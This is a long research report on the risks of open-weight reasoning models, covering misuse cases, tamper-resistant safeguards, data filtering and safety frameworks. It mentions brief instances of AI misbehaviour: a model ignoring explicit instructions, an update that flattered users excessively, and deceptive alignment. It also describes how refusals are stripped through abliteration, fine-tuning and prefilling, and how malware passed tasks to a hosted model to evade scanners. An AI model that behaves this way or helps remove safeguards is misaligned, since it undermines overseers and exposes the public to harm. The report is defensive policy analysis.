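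Download figures are good evidence that modified models are easy to get, but they are a very poor measure of the resulting harm. Even an accurate count of downloaders would not show how they use the models. Some want a model that doesn't refuse to write violent fiction, some test security for a living, and others are curious. The number who intend serious harm is probably tiny by comparison, and it needn't rise in step with downloads. Counts can also miss misuse, because a criminal group might download one copy and share it privately.

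Hugging Face can remove a modified model or suspend the account that uploaded it, but the original weights remain available, and anyone who knows how to abliterate them can upload a new copy under another name. Enforcement against modified versions alone therefore addresses a fairly small part of the problem.

### Documented misuse

The clearest case of a hostile group using an open-weight model is LameHug, malware that Ukraine's national computer emergency response team attributed to the Russian hacking group APT28 in July 2025. In Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025), two experts at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, explain how it worked. The attackers sent the malware from a compromised email account. It contained descriptions of tasks in ordinary language, which it sent to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face's online service, and it ran the commands the model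 returned. Because the harmful commands were not in the program itself, security software that scanned it would find little to flag.

The case is evidence that a state-linked group has used an open-weight model in an attack, but it reveals little about the particular dangers of modified reasoning models, because Qwen2.5-Coder is an ordinary coding model. The attackers used a hosted copy, so the provider could in principle have noticed the requests and cut off access, and the account gives no indication that they had removed the model's refusals. Gianpaolo Russo of MITRE called the operation "fairly primitive" and regarded it as a trial. The human operators had scripted all the control, and the model handled only small tasks.

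In a more recent case, reported by Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found in August 2026 that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. An agent consists of a language model and the software that lets it act, and the software can be open-source while the model is closed. Axios does not name the model, so the attack may or may not have involved an open-weight model.

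This list is short compared with the number of modified models in circulation. Few attackers may find these models useful yet, which would fit reports that much AI-generated malware has been poor. Misuse may also go undocumented, because using a private copy leaves little trace and investigators who find malware often can't tell which model helped write it. LameHug's model was unusually easy to identify because the malware contacted it by name over the internet. The small number of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence against widespread serious misuse.

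### Use by defenders

Defenders have also used these models. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that the company used GLM-5.2, an open model, in its investigation because safeguards on leading closed American models prevented them from helping. Investigators have to examine malicious code and reconstruct the attack, and strict safeguards can easily misclassify this work as an attempt to carry one out. The resulting refusals can delay the victim's response.

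Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. The company also offers to scan open-source projects' code when maintainers request it, and many of these maintainers could not pay for such a service.

Restricted access can bring similar benefits. Defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. The case for open release is stronger for people these programmes exclude and for organisations that cannot send sensitive data to an outside company during an incident.

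Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly software gets repaired. A defender who finds a flaw still has to write a fix and persuade users to install it, and many devices go months without updates or never receive any. GLM-5.3 Flash's cheapest success, at $20.40, was an exploit built from publicly known flaws. Such exploits threaten anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

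## Tests of safeguards meant to survive modification

GLM-5.3's refusals were easy to remove, like those of earlier open-weight models. Since before R1's release, researchers have been trying to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which are protections in a model's weights that are much harder to remove.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard meant to survive modification, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult. Ideally, restoring a dangerous ability would take as many resources as training a model with that ability from scratch. Strengthening the safeguard beyond that point would add nothing, because an attacker would train a new model instead. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, use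 the same comparison to define their attacker, who has full access to the weights but won't spend a significant fraction of the computing power that pre-training took.

The practical limit may be much lower. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that pre-training covers every subject, while an attacker who fine-tunes may need data on only one.

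### How researchers score a defence

Researchers test a defence by attacking their own copy of the protected model. They usually fine-tune it on text about the dangerous subject, then check how much ability has returned. Most of the tests use the WMDP multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%. A simple summary of the result is

share regained = (accuracy after attack − accuracy before attack) / (accuracy of undefended model − accuracy before attack)

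A defence that holds completely scores 0, and one that fails completely scores 1.

This number means little without the attacker's budget, which includes the data, the computing power and the number of fine-tuning steps (a step is one update of the weights from a small batch of text). Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare safeguards to safes in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. One common rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it does not cover other tools or longer attacks.

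Testers also have to measure how much the defence reduces the model's usefulness to honest users. For example, overwriting the weights with random numbers would make a model extremely tamper-resistant but useless.

How long a safeguard lasts during an attack also matters, because two models might end a long attack equally dangerous even though one stayed safe for most of it and the other became dangerous immediately. *TamperTest*, a framework for comparing defences, therefore measures safety and general ability throughout the fine-tuning and combines the results into one score.

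### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues' method is called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round of training, the researchers simulate short fine-tuning attacks, measure how well they worked, and adjust the original weights so that such attacks will work less well. The training minimises

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

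Here θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is high when the attack has restored the dangerous ability, and L_retain is high when the model has become worse at harmless text. The two λ values set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 8B for 750 rounds and then attacked the resulting model with 26 variations of fine-tuning, most lasting 500 steps. The table shows average accuracy for biology, and its last column is calculated from the others. RMU and LLMU are unlearning methods, which are meant to remove knowledge from a finished model.

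| Defence | Harmless questions | Dangerous subject, before attack | Dangerous subject, after attack | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% | – |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 86% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% | 77% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 17% |

TAR held up far better than unlearning alone, but it lowered accuracy on harmless questions by 12.6 points. Since guessing scores 25%, the model lost about 30% of its accuracy above chance. Few developers would accept that loss in a model they want people to use.

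TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

The table's averages hide some failures. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of fine-tuning got past TAR more easily than others, and an attacker needs only one kind that works.

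### Unlearning that hid the knowledge

LLMU trains a model to do badly on text about a dangerous subject, while RMU disrupts the activations that such text produces. Both lowered accuracy almost to the level of guessing, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy. This suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights, although a model fine-tuned on text about the subject could also have learned it again.

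To test whether the defences removed dangerous knowledge or only hid it, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on data without the dangerous material, which could not restore knowledge that was really gone. After they trained the TAR model on the harmless text whose content TAR was supposed to preserve, its accuracy on the dangerous questions largely recovered. They also tested RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representation of harmful answers towards random noise. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's willingness to give harmful answers. Both defences had apparently hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

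The same study repeated some of the original tests five times each, with random variation between runs. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks on TAR failed completely and a third only partly worked. In the repeats, all three attacks raised accuracy above 60% at least once, close to the undefended model's accuracy. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate for a single run but understated what a persistent attacker could achieve.

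RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated three settings, and in two of them the worst run left the model about as harmful as an undefended one.

How testers ask the questions also affects the result. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format but over 45% when testers sent them as ordinary chat messages. A later version fixed this but became too cautious about harmless biology.

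These findings probably led Tamirisa and colleagues to narrow their claim. They claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in the version of their paper that Qi and colleagues examined, but only "hundreds of steps" in a later version, which cites the durability study.

Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases. A safeguard that survives only harmless fine-tuning would also help a business that adapts a model in good faith. But TAR and RepNoise were presented as defences against deliberate attacks, and neither stopped them reliably.

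### Filtering the pre-training data

Instead of removing knowledge from a trained model, a developer can leave it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and the others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

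The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list, and a small classifier then checked whether the flagged documents were a concern. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the main training data.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to correct the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions. A model could therefore do fairly well without knowing any biology. This may partly explain why the early TAR model scored over 45% in chat format, though it doesn't explain scores above 60%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and created a version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options.

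On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no overall loss of ability outside biology. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of text about the dangerous subject, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods.

The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal response to dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly defeated circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. One would expect this result if the filtered models really lacked the knowledge. TAR and RepNoise did not show the same result.

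The researchers also taught filtered models false information about biological threats. This did not improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even false biology texts taught them enough to exploit weaknesses in the questions.

Filtering training data seems to stop models from learning specialised knowledge but not general behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to be rude or compliant from many sources, while precise scientific facts come from a few documents.

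Cybersecurity is a harder case for filtering because finding and fixing a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, and they give offensive hacking and defensive security as their example. The strongest evidence of danger from GLM-5.3 is in cybersecurity, so filtering, though the most promising safeguard, may be least suited to the most pressing risk.

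### What it costs to break the best defence

*Deep Ignorance* shows that filtering survives an attack of 10,000 steps, which is long compared with earlier tests. However, the attack used only 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train the model.

Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost at roughly $200. To project how quickly that cost will fall, the essay cites estimates that each year hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper for the same performance and better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of three. Together these make training about 4.2 times cheaper each year, although progress in algorithms is hard to extrapolate, according to the essay.

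Suppose a developer wants a safeguard that will still cost $10,000 to break in three years. If only hardware gets cheaper, the safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 to break today ($10,000 × 1.4³). At the combined rate, it would have to cost about $740,000 ($10,000 × 4.2³). The limit, which is the cost of training the model, also falls at the combined rate, so a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $135,000 in three years.

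Larger models may be more expensive to attack. The essay describes this with a power law:

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)^k

The cost C of breaking the safeguard on a model with N parameters can be estimated as C = C₀(N/N₀)^k, where C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters. If breaking the safeguard on a 7-billion-parameter model costs $200 and cost rises in proportion to size (k = 1), breaking it on a filtered model of R1's size would cost about $19,000. For the cost to reach the $740,000 target, k would have to be about 1.8.

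Even $19,000 may be too high, because R1 uses only 37 billion parameters per token, which would put the computing cost of the same attack closer to $1,100. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. The essay found no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size, so these figures are rough guesses.

The essay leaves out the cost of data, which O'Brien and colleagues think could be the main obstacle. They concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more. But creating the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000, and those are deliberately fairly harmless. Dangerous data might be much harder to assemble. This is a good reason to think filtering would stop an amateur who can rent computers but knows little biology. Filtering offers less protection against a trained biologist, or against anyone else once a biologist has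 shared the data or a modified model.

### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

Most of these defences assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model, but many attackers would try something simpler first. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested abliteration and prefilling on protected Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The defences included TAR and SEAM. SEAM links harmful and harmless abilities so that training the model to do harm also damages its general performance.

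The table shows success rates for the 8-billion-parameter model on two sets of harmful requests.

| Defence | BeaverTails, no attack | BeaverTails, abliterated | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration. TAR seems to have done better, but its results are inconsistent. The researchers produced up to 96 abliterated versions of each model and counted a success if any of them answered the request. When they chose a single version in advance, the success rate on BeaverTails was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. In a separate experiment in the same paper, however, the rate for TAR on BeaverTails was 83%. On HarmBench, TAR's rate is 33% in one table and 77% in another. The paper's general finding is convincing,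 but it is weak evidence of how well TAR resists abliteration.

Prefilling had a much smaller effect on the 8-billion-parameter models, raising success rates by less than ten points in every case. The researchers used one simple opening for all requests, so these increases are probably close to the minimum effect of prefilling.

Tamirisa and colleagues had said they were defending only against fine-tuning, so these results don't contradict their claim. But resistance to fine-tuning is less useful when easier attacks still work.

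Kuo and colleagues also propose abliteration-resistant tuning, a defence that simulates abliteration during training, as TAR simulates fine-tuning. Adding it to TAR lowered the success rate of abliteration from 83% to 67% and that of fine-tuning from 50% to 43%. Both attacks still succeed far too often for the combined defence to prevent misuse.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar conclusion about three other models, the largest being Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Attacks that required no training substantially increased harmful responses from all three, including a small model whose developers had built safety into its pre-training.

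Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse, so it should do little to supply knowledge the model never acquired. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a robust defence has to eliminate harmful knowledge rather than rely on refusals, which is also the argument for filtering.

### What changes with a reasoning model

A model without dangerous knowledge may still be able to use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, so the two defences complement each other. But every defence, including filtering and circuit breaking together, failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the supplied text.

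This weakness is probably more serious in a reasoning model. Answering a question from an abstract mostly requires finding the right sentence, whereas a model like R1 can compare several documents, identify what is missing and work out the consequences. With a search tool, it can also find the documents. The prompt can then supply the knowledge that a filter removed from the weights, without anyone modifying the model.

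O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. This is true of a single fact but less reassuring for a long technical task, where the hard part is often choosing between sources and applying them, and where a novice may not know what to search for.

A strong reasoning model might also reconstruct missing knowledge from related material that the filter left in. Researchers cannot yet predict which abilities will emerge from a given set of harmless data, which Casper and colleagues list as an open problem.

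Some of the filtered-out knowledge could also return by accident later in training. This could happen if a developer taught the filtered model to reason by distillation, as DeepSeek did with other companies' models, and used examples from an unfiltered model. The filter therefore has to cover the reasoning data as well as the pre-training data. Training on mathematics alone would probably be safe, judging by the harmless fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*, but that fine-tuning used Wikipedia articles, which are a poor substitute for reasoning examples.

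The closest thing to a full-scale test is gpt-oss-120b, which was pre-trained on filtered data. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a different model, so their study cannot isolate the effect of the filter. Casper and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the filter was ineffective, which seems too strong. *Deep Ignorance* can isolate the effect of filtering because its models differ mainly in their training data.

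The other evidence for tamper resistance comes from much smaller models. The largest model in the experiments above has 9 billion parameters, while R1 and GLM-5.3 each have more than 70 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions or to reason, and they stopped training at 550 billion tokens because of cost. Their results are a good reason to try filtering on a large reasoning model, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work.

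### Withheld modules and locked weights

Developers could also train dangerous knowledge into a separate module, publish the rest of the model, and give the module only to people they trust. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for hosted models, where a company could let approved users connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge. An open release of this kind would be safe only if the published part actually lacked the dangerous knowledge, so it would have to pass the same tests as a filtered model.

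Weights could be encrypted so that anyone could download the file but only approved hardware could decrypt and run it. This would block fine-tuning and abliteration unless someone extracted the decrypted weights, and a single leak would defeat the protection for every copy. Encryption would also prevent outside researchers from examining the model's activations and businesses from adapting the model freely. A hospital could still keep its patient data on site, but the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

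## What a safety framework for these models must cover

Researchers have not yet found a safeguard that stops a determined person from removing an open-weight reasoning model's refusals. A developer's safety framework, its rules for deciding whether and how to release a model, therefore has to settle the hardest questions before the weights are public. After release, safety depends mostly on hosting sites, businesses that adapt the model, and the people who defend systems attackers might target.

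### Requirements that follow from the tests

| What the tests found | What a framework should require |
|---|---|
| People can remove refusals cheaply and keep most of the model's ability | Test a copy without refusals, and base the decision on that copy |
| R1's trace often contains harmful detail when its answer does not | Grade traces and answers separately |
| A trace can omit what decided the answer | Disclose how anyone monitors the reasoning, and what this could miss |
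| A private copy has no outside filters or account checks | Set a lower limit on dangerous capability than for a hosted model |
| Nobody can recall published weights | Widen access in stages, with the option to stop |
| Fine-tuning undoes most safeguards, though data filtering lasts longer | Measure how long each safeguard survives, and state the attacker's budget |
| Many modified copies come from people other than the developer | Give duties to those who modify or host models |
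| Old copies keep working after the developer publishes a fix | Prepare an incident plan that works without recall |

Grading the reasoning trace matters more for an open-weight model than for one whose developer can hide the trace from users. In DeepSeek's HarmBench test, R1 scored much safer when its traces were not graded. A framework based only on final answers would use that better score, even though anyone running the model locally can also read the traces.

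Tse and colleagues want developers to disclose three things about reasoning: whether the model uses extended reasoning, whether safety monitoring covers the whole trace or only the final output, and what risk remains. The developer of an open model can answer the monitoring question only for its own service, so a business that runs R1 on its own servers has to answer it for that deployment. It would also help to know whether training penalised unsafe text in the trace, as DeepSeek's did, because such training makes a clean trace weaker evidence of safety.

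The checklist in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) would put more of this information in the document that accompanies a release. It covers whether the developer retested safety after distillation or preference tuning, and whether a person or a language model judged the results. It also includes a warning that safety properties do not automatically carry over to modified versions. Users of DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, would need to know that those models never went through R1's safety stage.

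Casper and colleagues show that a developer that cannot recall a model has fewer ways to respond when it proves harmful. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. An incident plan for an open model has to rely on public warnings, a corrected version, removal from the main hosting sites and early notice to likely targets.

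### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, wrote a detailed framework for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues designed it as a companion to a general framework for advanced AI, because many of the general rules assume that a developer can limit access, monitor use or withdraw a model. The open-weight framework applies only to models at or near the frontier in dangerous fields, so it does not cover most small chat models on Hugging Face.

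The framework assesses a release along four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where people run the model, and under what oversight
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, including careless users and faults in the model itself
- Enabling capability: what a well-resourced person could get out of the model after removing its safeguards and training it further
- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand the harm and recover, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on DNA orders

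Environment, threat and capability together determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much danger society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues ask for one overall judgement but provide no scale for any of the dimensions, so two careful assessors could easily disagree. They also don't say whose resilience counts. A bank may repair a flaw in days while a small clinic takes months, but attackers can use the same downloaded model against both.

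Tse and colleagues recommend a lower capability limit for open models than for hosted ones. The earlier formula for usable capability, ability × compliance, helps explain why. Suppose a developer will accept a usable capability of at most 0.20. A hosted model that answers 10% of harmful requests stays below that limit even if its ability is 1.0. If a downloaded copy complies with 95% of requests after someone removes its refusals, its ability can be at most about 0.21 (0.20 / 0.95). Real attackers and filters are less predictable than this, but the open model still needs a much lower limit on ability.

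To judge the threat, the framework divides people into four tiers by what they can do with the weights. The last column of this table adds the experiment closest to each tier from the evidence so far.

| Tier | What they can do | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Use published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools | The public jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model with one machine and public tools | Fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 |
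| Professional teams | Fully fine-tune a model and build agents around it | Anthropic's abliterated GLM-5.3 |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's | OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes sorting potential attackers before a release. This helps testers decide how much effort to put into a simulated attack. But it can make a release look safer than it is, because ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has modified.

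### Green, yellow and red zones

The assessment places each model in one of three zones. A model is in the green zone if its risk is broadly acceptable, both for the original and for modified copies people might make, including "uncensored" ones. The developer can then publish the weights with documentation and follow reports of how people use them.

In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures. The developer might release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or offer it only through an online service while evaluating a full release. A model enters the red zone if it crosses a red line, such as a specified level of ability in cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer then suspends or postpones the release.

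Customer checks, filters and limits on use make the risk of a hosted model in the yellow zone tolerable, but a downloaded copy has none of these. The stripped model must therefore be acceptable without them by the time the weights are public, which is the condition for the green zone. The framework doesn't make clear whether a staged release can end in publication while the model is still in the yellow zone.

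A developer also has to retest the model after any material change to its training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. Further post-training alone made GLM-5.3 far better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits, so an assessment of the older model would have been badly out of date.

### One hypothetical model

Suppose a developer has trained a reasoning model with 200 billion parameters. The developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, and the model refuses 95% of openly harmful requests. On a test of 200 exploit-building tasks, the model completes 10 with its refusals in place and 90 without them. The best open model already available completes 60 without refusals.

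The developer has to use the result of 90 successes out of 200 tasks, or 45%. The existing model succeeded on 30%, and the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about nine points, so the new model adds real risk. With only 20 tasks, a difference of nine successes to six could easily have been chance, so the size of the test can determine whether a release appears to add risk.

In biology, the stripped model does no better than existing models, even when testers fine-tune it and give it relevant papers. The testers also find harmful detail in 5% of the original model's answers and 20% of its reasoning traces. The figure for traces doesn't affect the zone, because the stripped copy is even worse, but a business needs that figure to decide whether to show the reasoning to customers.

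At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on one machine with eight 80-gigabyte processors. A skilled developer could therefore probably edit the weights to remove the model's refusals, and ordinary users could then use the modified copy through a careless hosting service. The deployment environment is anywhere with such a machine. Cyberattacks are the most serious concern, and they put the model in the yellow zone.

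The developer now gives security teams online access for eight weeks. The teams find 300 flaws in widely used software, and maintainers fix 240 of them. If users have installed half of those fixes by then, they are protected from 120 of the 300 flaws, or 40%. The stripped model can still complete 90 of the 200 tasks, so only resilience has improved.

The framework has no rule for whether 40% is enough. One assessor might publish the weights because defenders have had a head start, while another might wait because most of the flaws are still open to attack. If a rival released an equally capable open model during the eight weeks, the marginal risk would fall to almost nothing, even though the developer's model would be just as dangerous. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of how risk accumulates across releases, but they don't explain how a single developer should act on the results.

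### Loss of control and Z.ai's role

The framework's list of risks leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot regain it. Tse and colleagues say they left it out because there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

This is reasonable as a claim about how often models misbehave. GLM-5.3 ignored explicit instructions in Irregular's tests, but nothing suggests that publishing the weights caused this. Open weights do affect the consequences, because if a developer discovers after release that its model deceives its operators, it can withdraw a closed model but not an open one. Tse and colleagues themselves make this argument about ordinary flaws.

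The exclusion is also incomplete. The framework's red lines, taken from its companion, include loss of control, and its rule on disclosing reasoning is meant to address deceptive alignment, where a model forms a harmful intention but its visible output looks compliant. A developer that follows the framework should therefore test for such behaviour before release, even though the list of risks doesn't include it.

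Z.ai develops the models that the framework would govern, and three of the framework's eight named contributors are from the company. The document presents the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice because vetted security partners had access before the public. It doesn't place GLM-5.3 in a zone or report any tampering test results, although it calls adversarial fine-tuning tests necessary for open-weight release. Publicly applying the framework to GLM-5.3 would have demonstrated it much better.

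The strictest tier of testing also favours open-weight developers, because Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive evaluation and third-party audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones. The leading open models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, so this tier has probably applied to few models, if any. It would not have covered GLM-5.3 either, although that model could build exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview.

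Z.ai's involvement has advantages too. A company is more likely to follow rules it helped to write, and the document states plainly how easily people can remove current safeguards. But the framework is voluntary, and it gives no outside body the power to stop a release.

### How other proposals compare

Casper and colleagues take a narrower approach, listing 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas: training data, tamper-resistant training, tampering tests, staged deployment, and tracing models after release. They deliberately leave out identity checks, incident reporting and use policies, which Tse and colleagues cover. Their list shows that developers do not yet know how to build some of the safeguards a framework might require. It is more realistic to require developers to measure how long a safeguard lasts than to require one that lasts indefinitely.

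Current practice falls far short of either document. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices for the particular risks of open weights (PE1 to PE4) and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four practices, and most met none. Better frameworks will therefore achieve little unless developers have a stronger reason to follow them.

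A safety framework may need to account for the cost of testing. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) uses "proportionality" in the legal sense, that a rule should not impose more of a burden than its purpose requires. A regulator would need to know which of two tests is cheaper and whether it is equally informative, and the paper treats both as open research questions. For open-weight models, a cheap abliteration test might reveal most of what expensive fine-tuning would, but the developer of a highly capable model would need to check this before relying on it.

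*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a shorter proposal that the American company Thinking Machines published in July 2026, describes how the company tested its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran internal tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no more help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than existing open models do. One of the outside testers, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage, so the testing covered the risk that Concordia AI and Z.ai leave off their list.

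The post gives no scores, so readers cannot check these comparisons. Thinking Machines also acknowledges that Inkling is not among the most capable models, which made the decision fairly easy. It has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage of access to the next, or how to measure whether society is ready. The hypothetical developer above would face the same questions.

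The proposals agree on most of the main points, but they are not fully independent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends worst-case testing, data filtering, methods for tracing harmful models and stronger societal resilience. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of that document, led the paper on open problems, co-wrote the study with Paskov and gave feedback on the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework. Two of that framework's contributors also worked on the Singapore document. The recommendations have good experimental support, but their repetition across several documents adds little to that support.

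### Which rules are binding

| Rule | Status | What it means for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Lighter duties for open-source models, unless they pose systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Details on evaluation, incident reports and security |
| European Commission guidelines | Non-binding interpretation of the Act | When someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties |
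| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Advisory | Shared rules, warnings to users and prohibited uses |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Transparency and incident reports for the largest models |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai framework | Voluntary | Zones, worst-case tests and staged release |

Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties to document their models for regulators and downstream businesses. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply if a model poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect it against theft or attack.

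The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb gives a rough figure for R1:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Training with 37 billion parameters per token on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. R1's later training to reason would add little to that total. The automatic presumption would therefore probably not apply to R1, the best-known open-weight reasoning model, though the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold. A limit based on training compute is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do after good post-training.

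The rule for people who modify models has a similar weakness. According to Gomes, under the Commission's guidelines only a significant modification makes someone a provider with duties of their own. The indicative threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original model, which for R1 would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ calculations. Anthropic's abliteration of the larger GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 processor hours, or at most about 8 × 10²¹ calculations if each processor performs 10¹⁵ a second. Someone could therefore remove R1's refusals with less than a hundredth of the threshold computation.

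Tse and colleagues instead describe the test as whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing all refusals from a frontier model could meet that test, however little computing power it takes. A rule based on effect would suit these models better than one based on computation, but regulators would find it harder to apply. Gomes adds that businesses deploying modified models can be liable for harm under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. That liability gives a company a reason to test its copy but is unlikely to worry an anonymous uploader.

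National Technical Committee 260, a Chinese cybersecurity standards body, has an advisory AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Tse and colleagues, it calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and their security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. They refer to version 2.0 but cite version 3.0, from September 2026. The recommendations could have considerable influence even without legal force, because China produces many of the leading open-weight models.

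In the United States, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Training R1 took an estimated total of about a thirtieth of that. At the federal level, CAISI has tested models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, but its published assessments impose no duties on developers or on people who download the models.

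### The case against restriction

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that limits on open weights can reduce safety if people have no supervised alternative. According to research he cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics processors AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large clusters of these processors. Most governments therefore cannot train a frontier model, and an open-weight model may be the only strong one they can run and adapt without sending data to a foreign company.

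Safety research also depends on access to models. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a researcher said the benefits of this research and of spreading power more widely are hard to overstate, before listing the dangers. Closed systems can also fail defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July attack.

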